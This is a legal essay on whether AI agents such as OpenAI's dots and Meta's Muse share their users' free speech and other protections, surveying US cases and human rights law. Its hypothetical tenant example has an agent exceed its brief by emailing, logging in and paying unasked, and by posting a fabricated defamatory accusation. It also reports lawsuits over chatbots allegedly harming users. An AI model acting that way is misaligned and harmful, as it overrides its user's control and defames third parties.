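# Do AI agents acting for users inherit their principals' legal protections?

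## AI agents, the people they act for, and what legal protection means

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for someone by taking steps of its own, such as browsing, writing, sending messages or paying. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, usually the user, though it can be the developer or a business that deploys the agent. In the older legal sense, an "agent" is a person who has agreed to act for a principal under that principal's control, and under current law software cannot be one. But people have legal rights when they speak, read or complain to an official, and they increasingly do these things through software. Any legal protection for an AI agent's words and acts is probably derivative, meaning that it exists only because some person's right covers them.

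For years this question was mostly about chatbots, which answer the person using them, but agents also deal with other people. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers on a $100-a-month plan, and on 2 December it opened them to those who pay $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They can now also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, and a feature called Wallet completes purchases once the user approves. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices, without being asked, that the price of a television the user bought a few weeks earlier has dropped by $300. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, with the user's approval, starts a refund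 request.

Meta's rival agent, Muse, does much the same. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it fills in forms, books travel, negotiates for the user and pays with a one-time card number. It checks with the user before sending an email or buying something. Users also choose how much access it gets, such as whether it can only read their mail or also send mail for them.

An agent starts from the user's instruction or from something it has stored about her. The company's software passes this to a language model, along with whatever content the agent currently has access to, such as a web page. The model returns a next step, such as clicking a button or typing text. A browser or an app connection carries out that step, the website responds, and the new page goes back to the model. These steps repeat until the job is done or the agent needs approval.

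Where the browser runs may matter legally. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser has an assistant that can perform tasks on Amazon's site. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, wrote that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon, according to the passage in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026). On 4 August 2026 the court concluded that the user, with the tool's help, is probably the one who accesses Amazon's computers. It therefore lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains. Muse has its own browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, and each dot has a cloud computer too, according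 to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. A request from one of those machines doesn't start on the user's computer, so it is less obvious that the court's reasoning would apply to it.

Companies describe their agents both as independent and as extensions of the user. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* includes the headings "Dots can work on their own" and "Dots are an extension of you". These marketing lines have no legal force, but the disagreement over protection is largely about which is closer to the truth.

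### Whose right it would be

In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brown (2026) lists three parties whose speech rights might be at stake when a government regulates a chatbot: the AI system, its user and its developer.

Hardly anyone argues that an AI system has its own claim to legal protection. The usual objection is that rights protect interests and software has none. John Basl and Joseph Bowen, whose argument Brown sets out, reason that only a being with well-being can hold rights, that well-being requires consciousness, and that AI is not conscious. The last premise is the weakest. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious or is likely to find out soon. Still, even a conscious system would not automatically have a right to speak. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn think that today's language models cannot even make assertions,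 because asserting something means risking sanction if it proves unreliable, and losing credibility is not bad for a language model.

Some legal scholars disagree. In 2016, Toni Massaro and Helen Norton suggested that AI systems might become independent and smart enough for their speech to count as their own. In 2022, Garvey argued that some kinds of AI already qualify for free speech protection, partly on the ground that much human speech is unreflective too. Brown replies that people can endorse or reject what they have said, even when they don't, and that there is reason to doubt that AI systems can do this. That seems a fair answer for current systems, though it depends on facts about them that could change.

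Companies have also come close to making the claim. Character.AI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces one over a mass shooting. According to Navaroli (2026), in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, the defence in both cases claimed speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker". But the companies, not the AI systems, stood to lose. A right that exists to protect the people behind an entity is still derivative, as a corporation's rights are.

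The possible holders of legal protection are people and companies. The user might have a right to speak through the agent or to receive what it finds. The developer might have a right in how it designed the agent's output. Agents also involve outsiders, such as the person who receives an email or reads a review, who are absent from a private chat with a chatbot. Brown treats a user who publishes AI-generated material elsewhere as a separate case. An agent that sends messages is closer to that case than to a chat, except that its user may never have read the messages.

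### What the First Amendment covers and when it protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It originally limited Congress, and courts now apply it to states and cities as well, but it does not bind private companies. If a shopping site blocks every AI agent, the user has no First Amendment claim against the site. Some philosophers think the largest platforms have a moral duty to respect free expression; Matthew Kramer, whom Brown quotes, argues that these platforms have become public forums. American constitutional law imposes no such duty. It may even favour the site, since the Supreme Court reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media platforms make their own expressive choices when they decide which posts to display and in what order.

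People can raise the First Amendment against a private person who sues them, but not against a private website that shuts them out. A libel plaintiff, for example, asks a court to enforce state law, and the Supreme Court has treated that enforcement as government action since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

The everyday phrase "protected speech" blurs a legal distinction between coverage and protection. The First Amendment *covers* an act if it applies to that act at all. It *protects* the act from a particular law if that law fails the test a court applies. Driving too fast is not covered, so a legislature needs only a rational reason to punish it. An act can also be covered but not protected. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court was willing to assume that burning a draft card in protest was expression, but it still upheld the conviction. To decide whether conduct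 without words is covered, courts have generally used a test from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), which requires that the person intend to convey a message and that the audience be likely to understand it. The intent requirement is hard to apply to an AI agent because it is unclear whose intention would count.

When the First Amendment covers an act, how courts judge a law restricting it depends heavily on why the law applies. A law is content-based if it applies because of what someone says, as a ban on agents that discuss abortion would. Courts usually test such laws by strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Most laws fail this test, even if the government had good motives. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a town's rules on outdoor signs because they set different limits for political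 signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to an event. The rules were content-based whether or not the town disliked anyone's message.

A cap on how many emails any agent may send in an hour would burden speech regardless of its content, so a court would apply the milder test called intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than that interest requires. Governments often pass this test. Much of any dispute over a rule for agents would therefore be about which test applies, a question that comes up only if the First Amendment covers the agent's act.

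The government may also punish some categories of speech because of their content. These include defamation (false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation), true threats (serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence), fraud, and incitement to imminent crime. For several of these categories, the Supreme Court requires proof of the speaker's state of mind. A public official who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In a prosecution for threats, under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the state must show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Because these rules depend on the speaker's state of mind, they are hard to apply when software generated the words and its user never saw them.

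A person might also want an agent to share protections other than free speech, such as her permission to enter an account or her right to keep certain conversations confidential. These come from other bodies of law, so an answer about speech does not settle whether the agent shares them.

### A tenant with broken heating

Suppose the heating in a flat has failed and the landlord isn't replying. The tenant tells her agent to get it fixed, and goes to work. By the evening the agent has done five things:

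- It has found the city's inspection records for the building and summarised them for her.
- It has logged in to her tenant account on the landlord's website and downloaded her messages.
- It has emailed a city councillor in her name.
- It has posted a public review of the landlord, with an accusation that it invented: that he forged a safety certificate.
- It has hired a repairer and paid him with her money.

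She asked for a working heating system and specified none of these steps.

If the city made it illegal for AI agents to summarise inspection records, would the ban violate a right of hers, given that no person wrote the summary? If the landlord's website forbids automated visitors in its terms of use, does her permission to open the account extend to software acting for her? The email to the councillor looks like the kind of political speech that the First Amendment most clearly protects, but is it her speech if she never read it? The review is worse for her. The accusation is false, she didn't know about it, and it is doubtful whether the agent can know anything in the sense that defamation law requires, so who has defamed the landlord? If a legal limit on what agents may buy stopped the agent from paying the repairer, would that raise any question about speech? Her settings complicate all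 of these questions, since an agent that asks before it sends or pays would have shown her at least some of the steps first.

Writers on AI and free speech start from five places. Cass Sunstein, and separately Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, start from the user's right to receive information, which they think can protect output even if whatever produced it has no rights. Brown offers a version of the view that the user speaks through the software, suggesting that a person who posts AI-generated material presumably endorses its message and has a free speech interest in it. Lawyers for technology companies, with support from Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, start from the developer, either as a speaker in its own right or as an intermediary that shapes its system's output, much as a platform arranges other people's posts. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brought the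 Character.AI case, takes the opposite side, as does a group of Stanford law graduates who, Navaroli reports, hold that words are speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from agency law and treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, for which the people and companies behind them must answer.

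## The view that protection comes from the user's right to receive information

People can have a right to read something even when its author has no right to publish it. American courts periodically hold that the dead have no constitutional rights, but a state that banned Machiavelli's books would still violate the First Amendment rights of his living readers. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) apply this reasoning to AI programs. They accept that a program has no self to express and no rights, and they find it hard to say whether a company is speaking when its program generates text that nobody there could have predicted. They consider the user's right to read the program's answer the strongest reason for protecting it.

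Their argument starts from the constitutional text. The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech" without specifying whose. The Fourteenth Amendment, which applies that protection to the states, refers to the liberty of persons, but that liberty can include hearing as well as speaking. Volokh and colleagues also appeal to the purposes of free speech. Voters need information to make decisions, and people looking for the truth need to compare rival ideas, so readers have at least as much at stake as writers. If a state restricted AI output about abortion or climate change, users would lose arguments that might have persuaded them, and it's unclear why that loss should matter less because software composed the arguments.

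In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that what matters is a text's effect on its reader, wherever it came from. Barthold also answers the objection that people may only have a right to whatever information is left once the government has regulated AI companies. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they didn't know what was in it. A seller who had to answer for every book would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold thinks a rule that makes an AI company overcautious likewise takes information away from its users.

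### Four cases about readers and listeners

The closest precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal statute told the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Post Office stopped Corliss Lamont's copy of the *Peking Review*, and he sued. Although addressees only had to return a card, the Supreme Court struck the statute down as a limit on their own First Amendment rights, partly because people would hesitate to ask officially for something their government considered treasonous. By the same logic, a state would have trouble requiring people to register before they could ask an AI agent about politics.

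Lamont didn't need to show that the sender had any rights. Justice Brennan noted in a separate opinion that this would have been difficult, since the senders were foreign governments. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, argues that a chatbot's user likewise has a claim of her own even though the chatbot has none. That seems right insofar as *Lamont* establishes that the source needs no rights. But people wrote the *Peking Review*, the magazine addressed to Lamont, so the case leaves open whether the source has to be human.

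*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) separated the recipient's rights from the source's even more sharply. Officers searching a man's home for evidence of illegal betting found pornographic films, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene material. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may not punish someone merely for having such films at home. The First Amendment does not usually protect obscenity, so the viewer had a right that the seller lacked.

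However, the *Stanley* opinion rests partly on the privacy of the home. Barthold concedes this but thinks it changes little, since people also use AI at home. *United States v. Reidel* (1971) is a bigger problem. In that case, the Court upheld a federal ban on mailing obscene material, even to adults who had asked for it. The right to possess something privately did not bring a right to have others supply it, and users of AI agents normally depend on a company's servers to supply the output. If courts put AI output outside the First Amendment, as they do obscenity, the tenant might be free to read a summary already on her laptop while the state stopped the company from sending her another. *Smith* wouldn't help her, because the Court's concern there was the loss of lawful books. So the listener argument still needs a reason to think that the First Amendment covers AI output.

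In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against the listeners. American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at their universities. An immigration statute excluded advocates of communism, and the Attorney General refused to make an exception. Mandel, a foreigner outside the country, had no constitutional right to enter it, but the Court accepted that the professors' right to receive ideas was at stake. It also rejected the government's argument that they could read his books or listen to him by telephone instead, since face-to-face debate may have qualities of its own. This reasoning would help the tenant if the city told her to read the inspection records herself.

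But the professors lost. The Court held that when the executive excludes a foreigner for a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, judges should not weigh that reason against the listeners' interest. Volokh and colleagues cite the case to support the right to receive information, but Barthold leaves it off the list of helpful precedents and calls it a wash. Barthold's description is fairer. The case suggests that listeners may get little help when the government acts under a power that isn't mainly about speech, and many rules for agents will probably concern things like payments and access to computers.

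Virginia used to punish pharmacists for advertising prescription drug prices. In Richmond, 40 tablets of one antibiotic could cost anything from $2.59 to $6, and customers sued because they wanted to know which pharmacies charged less. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the state could not keep the public ignorant of lawful prices. The Court observed that a consumer's interest in such information may be keener than her interest in the most urgent political debate. The ruling is useful for AI agents because much of what they tell people is also practical information.

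The same opinion contains the sentence that is hardest to reconcile with the listener argument: "Freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker." The Court then said that where a speaker exists, the protection covers the communication, its source and its recipients. Volokh and colleagues quote from the second sentence but not the first. Virginia's pharmacists were willing to advertise, so the Court didn't have to decide what happens when nobody is speaking. Still, a critic can reasonably read the passage to mean that a listener's right always depends on a speaker. Barthold admits that the Court has sometimes described the right this way, but points to other opinions that treat the public's access to information as valuable in itself.

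The sentence can also be read more narrowly, to mean only that listeners can't force anyone to talk. This reading fits the case better, since the dispute was over whether customers could challenge a ban on someone else's advertising. An AI company that sells its service to the public is willing to supply the output. But the argument then depends on that willingness, so it is a little less independent of the supplier than its supporters suggest.

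A listener must also have standing to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts, including posts about COVID-19. They argued, among other things, that this injured them as readers. The Supreme Court called that argument "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over the removal of anyone else's posts. The Court required a concrete, specific connection between listener and speaker. Its examples of listeners with such a connection were the professors who had invited Mandel to speak and the Virginia consumers who challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices.

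The tenant would probably pass this test if a law stopped her own agent from summarising inspection records, because she asked for the summary. Someone who merely thinks the public should see more AI-written reviews would not pass. But the test refers to a connection with a *speaker*, and it isn't obvious who the speaker would be in the tenant's case.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, the conversations became romantic and sexual, and he grew dependent on them. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team, and his therapist didn't know about the app. In February 2024 he took his own life, moments after a chatbot urged him to come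 home to it.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the companies had been negligent and failed to warn about its dangers. She also brought claims for wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred all of her claims because the chatbot's output was speech that its users had a right to receive.

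Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on that request in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. At that stage she had to take Garcia's allegations as true. She first considered whether the company could assert its users' rights. Litigants normally can't assert someone else's rights unless they have a close relationship with that person and something hinders that person from protecting their own interests. Courts apply these conditions loosely to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men the law barred it from selling to. Conway thought Character Technologies was like the beer vendor, and allowed it to assert its users' right to receive the output.

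This part of the order could matter a good deal to companies that sell agents because, if sued, they could assert their users' right to receive information without having to prove that they were speakers themselves. *Murthy* would not necessarily prevent this, because the readers in that case were plaintiffs who had to show their own injury, whereas Character Technologies was a defendant.

But Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". They had compared the chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. She replied that the question was how the chatbot resembled them. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot. In her view speech has to be expressive, and she relied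 on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, where Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Character.AI's output looked closer to that situation, so Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

Supporters of the listener argument want a court to look at what reached the user, which is supposed to make it unnecessary to look for a human choice behind the output. Conway did look for such a choice. The free speech organisation FIRE (2025) objected in a brief that assembling words into intelligible messages is about as clear an example of speech as there is, no matter whose rights are involved. Dobson Santiago proposes that courts ask only whether the output carried meaning for the person who read it.

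This view may protect too much, because people also learn from clouds and tree rings, and a right to look at them isn't freedom of speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance (2025)* similarly objects that hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech. The best reply comes from Volokh and colleagues, who note that developers design AI models to generate content that people will understand. Nobody designs clouds to do that, so the two cases differ, but this distinction relies on the developers' purpose as well as the user's right to receive information.

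Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She allowed the product liability claims to continue as far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the inability to exclude indecent content, and chatbots that imitated human hesitation. Part of the case might therefore have survived even if she had called the chatbots' output speech.

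Dobson Santiago welcomes this division because it keeps the listener's right from defeating ordinary consumer protection, but worries that it fails in the cases that matter most. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates. But if a company builds a chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking, the fault in the design is largely what the chatbot says to him. Some features of agents are easier to classify. For instance, whether an agent asks before it spends money has little to do with the ideas it conveys.

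Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE supported the request because early rulings about new technology can shape the law for decades. No appeals court ruled on the question. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Conway's order stands, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and she expressly left the question open. The issue has since come up again in the case over the mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow, who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a shield, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting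 Suit*.

### How far the right reaches when an agent acts

The listener argument works best for the first thing the tenant's agent did, summarising the city's inspection records for her. She wanted to read the summary, and a ban would have kept it from her. The argument works about as well for the dot that notices a cheaper television, since Virginia's drug buyers won the right to see prices. It is weaker for the refund request that the dot then starts, because the request goes to the shop and the user has nothing to read until the shop replies.

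Almost everything an agent does could end up informing its user, so a broad reading of the right to receive information could protect nearly all of it. The Supreme Court rejected an argument of this kind in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), three weeks before it decided *Lamont*. A man wanted to visit Cuba to see conditions there for himself, and the State Department refused to validate his passport for the trip. The Court agreed that the restriction reduced the flow of information but upheld it anyway. It remarked that almost any limit on action could be "clothed by ingenious argument in the garb of decreased data flow", and gave the example that the ban on entering the White House without permission also keeps citizens from learning things.

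The agent's login to the landlord's website is more like the trip to Cuba than like Lamont's magazine. Nobody doubts that the tenant may read her messages once she has them, but that doesn't give her software a right to enter someone else's computer to fetch them. Any such right would have to come from the permission she has as an account holder or from some other body of law.

When the agent writes to other people, the right to receive belongs to the recipients. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), one of the cases on Barthold's list, the Supreme Court held that a town could not forbid people to go from door to door with leaflets, because each householder should decide what to accept. A householder can also refuse, and in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) the Court upheld a law that let people stop a company from sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. Protection that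 comes from a recipient's right lasts only while she is willing to receive the message. A councillor may well want to hear about broken heating, whoever drafted the email, but she may not want four hundred such emails from agents in one morning.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who doubts that AI output deserves this protection, points to *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), in which a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain foreigners, even though many Americans could have listened to them. The Supreme Court affirmed without a full opinion. Volokh and colleagues reply that the case turned on special rules about foreigners taking part in elections and similar processes of government. They are probably right, but their reply helps agents less than chatbots. A legislature could argue that software, like a foreign visitor, is not a member of the political community, and could use *Bluman*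 to defend limits on what agents do in an election campaign. A councillor could also reasonably want to know that a program wrote to her, and Volokh and colleagues accept that some disclosure rules for AI speech may be constitutional because they give listeners more information.

Readers of the tenant's review are also willing recipients, and they would benefit from an accurate account of the landlord, but they have little interest in receiving an accusation that an agent invented. Volokh (2024) writes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output protected by the First Amendment is still subject to defamation law and the other established exceptions. The right to receive information therefore gives the false part of the review very little protection, even if it protects the rest.

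Hiring the repairer also involves words, and he presumably wanted the work. But a law capping what an agent may spend would apply to the payment regardless of what anyone wrote. *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* protected information about drug prices but left the state free to regulate drug sales.

Agents also generate a lot of text that no person will read, such as the model's instructions to a browser. If the repairer also has an agent, the two agents might settle the price and the time of the visit in messages that neither person sees. An argument that depends on human listeners gives little support for protecting such text, except where restricting it would change what someone eventually reads.

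### The right to receive information outside the United States

The right to receive information, which American courts had to infer, is explicit in human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". Aswad (2026) argues in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* that this covers a person's right to seek and receive AI output. A government could still restrict the output, but only by law and only where necessary for one of the aims the treaty lists, such as protecting other people's reputations. The United States is a party to the treaty but declared that these provisions are not directly enforceable in its courts, so the tenant could not win a case there by citing it.

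Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects the freedom to receive and impart information, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to technology for receiving information. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), the court held that Switzerland had violated the rights of a company that wanted to pick up Soviet television signals with a satellite dish. But the willing-speaker problem exists in Europe too. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the court said the right basically prohibits governments from stopping people from receiving what others "wish or may be willing to impart". It is no clearer in Europe than in America whether an AI system or the company running it would count as one of those "others".

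European law may go further when the obstacle is a private party. A Swedish landlord evicted a family who had refused to take down a satellite dish, which they used to watch television in Arabic and Farsi. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), the European court held that Sweden had violated Article 10 because its courts had allowed the eviction without giving enough weight to the family's interest in receiving information. The First Amendment would probably not have helped an American family in the same position. A European user whom a website had shut out could at least base an argument on the ruling, though it doesn't require websites to admit AI agents.

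None of this clearly protects what agents do. A guidance note on generative AI and freedom of expression from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, includes "actions" among the things such systems can generate, but this describes the technology and doesn't establish that Article 10 protects those actions. Aswad argues that, under the international standard, the right to impart information protects people who share AI output as part of their own speech. This would cover the tenant if she read the agent's summary and forwarded it to her neighbours. It is harder to say that she shared the email to the councillor, because she never saw it.

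## The view that the user speaks through the agent

On this view, the messages an AI agent sends are its user's speech. Similarly, when a manager asks a secretary to write a letter, then reads and signs it, the letter is the manager's speech even though the secretary chose the words. This view would fill a gap left by the right to receive information. If the tenant's email to the councillor is her own speech, she is the willing speaker, and the email's protection doesn't depend on whether the councillor wants to read it.

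Salib (2024) attributes to Cass Sunstein a version of the view that the output of today's AI systems is best understood as the protected speech of their users, but rejects it in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target*, which criticises state bills on chatbots, adds that a user who writes a prompt is choosing words to communicate ideas. That makes the prompt her speech, but it doesn't make the answer hers, just as asking a librarian a question doesn't make the librarian's reply the speech of the person who asked. Supporters need a reason to treat words the user never chose as her speech, and the best place to look for one is in cases about people who speak through others.

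### Speaking through hired people and organisations

In 1984 Paul Grant and other campaigners in Colorado wanted a public vote on deregulating the state's trucking industry. They needed 46,737 signatures within six months, but Colorado made it a felony to pay circulators, the people who collect signatures. A trial judge upheld the ban, partly because the campaigners could still pay people to advertise their cause in other ways. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the ban reduced the number of people who could carry the campaigners' message, and therefore the size of their audience. The Court upheld the campaigners' own right, referring to "their speech through petition circulators", and held that they could choose the means they thought most effective.

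The campaigners only loosely controlled what their circulators said. State officials approved the petition's title and summary in advance, but the conversations were partly improvised. Grant testified that a circulator stops someone in the street, spends a minute or two explaining the proposal, and tries to come up with more arguments if the person hesitates. The Court treated these conversations as political speech of the most protected kind.

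This makes *Meyer* the most useful precedent for people who speak through AI agents. The case establishes that people may choose how to spread their message, but it establishes less clearly that every word their helpers say is theirs. A ban on using agents to write to officials would take away a means of speaking, so the tenant could rely on *Meyer* directly. If a state penalised a particular sentence in her agent's email, a court would have to decide whose sentence it was.

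North Carolina presumed that a professional fundraiser's fee was unreasonable if it exceeded 35% of the money raised, and allowed challenges to fees between 20% and 35%. It also required fundraisers to get a licence before they started and to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. Fundraisers, charities and donors sued together, and in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) the Supreme Court struck down the fee limits and both requirements. It thought the fee limits restricted speech, whether that speech was the charities' or the fundraisers'. The charities controlled whom they hired and what kind of campaign they ran, and the Court held that speakers know better than the government how to say what they want to say.

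The dissenters in *Riley* argued that the law regulated only the fundraisers. The majority replied that fining a fundraiser for what it says on a charity's behalf directly affects the charity's speech. By the same reasoning, a state couldn't necessarily avoid the tenant's rights by fining the company that runs her agent. But the Court wrote that a state may require fundraisers to disclose clearly that they are professionals. A state could probably require an agent to identify itself as software, too, even if the message counts as the user's.

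Clients usually have even less control over their lawyers' words. Congress funds free legal help for poor people through the Legal Services Corporation, and from 1996 it barred the organisations it funded from challenging welfare laws. If a judge asked one of their lawyers whether a statute raised a constitutional concern, the lawyer could not answer. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down this restriction by five votes to four. It said the dispute was about the rights of the funded organisations and their clients, and wrote that the lawyer speaks "on the behalf of his or her private, indigent client". The client decides to claim the benefit, but the lawyer uses independent judgment to work out the argument, in a brief that few clients could have written and some probably wouldn't follow.

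That sounds like the tenant, who gave her agent a goal and left the details to it. However, the government had defended the condition by citing an earlier case in which it had paid doctors to deliver its own message. To reject that defence, the Court only needed to find that the lawyers weren't speaking for the government. It didn't have to decide whether the speech was the lawyer's or the client's. It also relied heavily on the harm to the courts if lawyers couldn't raise serious arguments, and nothing similar is at stake when an agent reviews a landlord.

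Organisations can speak only through people. Citizens United, a non-profit corporation, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on demand during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from spending their general funds on such broadcasts shortly before an election. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban and upheld the corporation's own right to speak. Citizens United had produced the film itself, so it had almost complete control over the message.

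*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws two lessons from this ruling. The first is that if a corporation may spend money to amplify its message, a person may plausibly use a language model to amplify hers. The second is that the Court reasoned that corporations are associations of citizens who have their own speech rights, and a language model isn't such an association. The ruling therefore helps a user who wants to spread her own message more widely, but it does little to show that text she hasn't read is her speech.

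The Supreme Court has also protected the physical tools of speech. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only the larger publishers paid. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court held that the tax violated the newspaper's rights. It had already struck down a Louisiana tax on larger newspapers' advertising revenue in *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936). In both cases the right belonged to the publisher, which fully controlled what it printed. A speaker in a discussion published by FIRE said freedom of the press "means Ben Franklin is free to operate the press".

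A state may still charge newspapers the same sales tax as everyone else, since the Court objected to singling out the press. A special tax on agents that write to politicians would therefore be vulnerable, while a tax on all software subscriptions probably wouldn't be.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI agent is like a petition circulator in that it chooses many of its own words, and like a newspaper's ink in that it has no rights and understands nothing. But the circulators were people with First Amendment rights who understood what they were saying, and people chose every word that the newspaper printed. None of these cases involved a thing without rights or understanding that composed words its user hadn't seen. A court that ruled for the tenant would have to combine the two lines of cases, and it could reasonably decline to.

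How much this matters depends partly on whether the go-betweens' own rights affected the results. They may have in *Riley*, where the Court noted that a fundraiser has an independent First Amendment interest in what it says, even when paid to say it. *Meyer* is better for users because the Court wrote about the campaigners' message and their choice of means, and its reasoning would work about as well if the circulators had no rights.

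The go-betweens also understood what they were saying, which is harder to dismiss. Colorado argued that payment would tempt circulators to accept false signatures. The Court in *Meyer* found no evidence for this, and observed that professionals depend on a reputation for honesty to get more work. Colorado also required circulators to swear that each signature was genuine to the best of their knowledge, and made forging one a crime. An agent can't swear to anything or be deterred by prosecution, although the company that sells it has a reputation to lose. A state that restricted agents could also offer better evidence than Colorado did, because AI systems are known to invent facts, as the tenant's agent did in its review.

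Opponents can also cite *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that American groups "cannot export their own First Amendment rights" to the foreign organisations they worked through. Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy against prostitution, and in 2013 the Court held that the government could not impose this condition on American groups. Some of these groups worked through affiliates incorporated in other countries, which shared their names, logos and goals, and in the 2020 case they asked for these affiliates to be exempt as well.

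Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, dissented because he thought the case was about the Americans' own speech. He wrote that audiences judge who is speaking from what they perceive, not from "corporate paperwork they will never see". His approach would suit an AI agent that writes from its user's account and signs her name, because the councillor would take the email to be from the tenant. The majority thought that asking how closely an affiliate was identified with an American group would lead courts to draw arbitrary lines. It distinguished earlier rulings about misattributed speech, such as *Hurley* (1995), because in those cases the government had forced one speaker to carry another's message.

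The ruling probably weakens the user's claim less than it first appears to. The majority relied on the principles that foreigners abroad have no rights under the US Constitution and that separately incorporated organisations are separate legal persons. Neither principle applies to an AI agent working for an American. Software isn't a legal person, so the tenant isn't trying to pass her rights to anyone. The case does show that sharing a name and a message with a protected speaker isn't always enough to be protected. Nor should it be, since a forger can also send email in the tenant's name, and that email wouldn't be her speech.

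### How much direction is enough

The user's claim is strongest when she dictates the text and nearly as strong when she approves a draft. It is weaker when she sets only a goal, and usually weakest when a standing instruction produces thousands of messages that nobody reads.

If the tenant dictates an email and the agent only types and sends it, the agent is acting as a keyboard, even if it corrects her spelling. Hardly anyone would deny that the email is hers.

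Approving a draft is different because she didn't write it, but people often speak in words that someone else wrote. Politicians deliver their speechwriters' speeches, and the people who signed Grant's petition hadn't drafted it. Colorado's petition forms warned signers in red not to sign unless they had read the proposal, or had it read to them, and understood it. It would be sensible to require the same of users who approve an agent's drafts. Since Muse asks before sending an email, many of its messages should qualify. The claim that she is speaking is weaker if she approves forty drafts in a minute without opening them.

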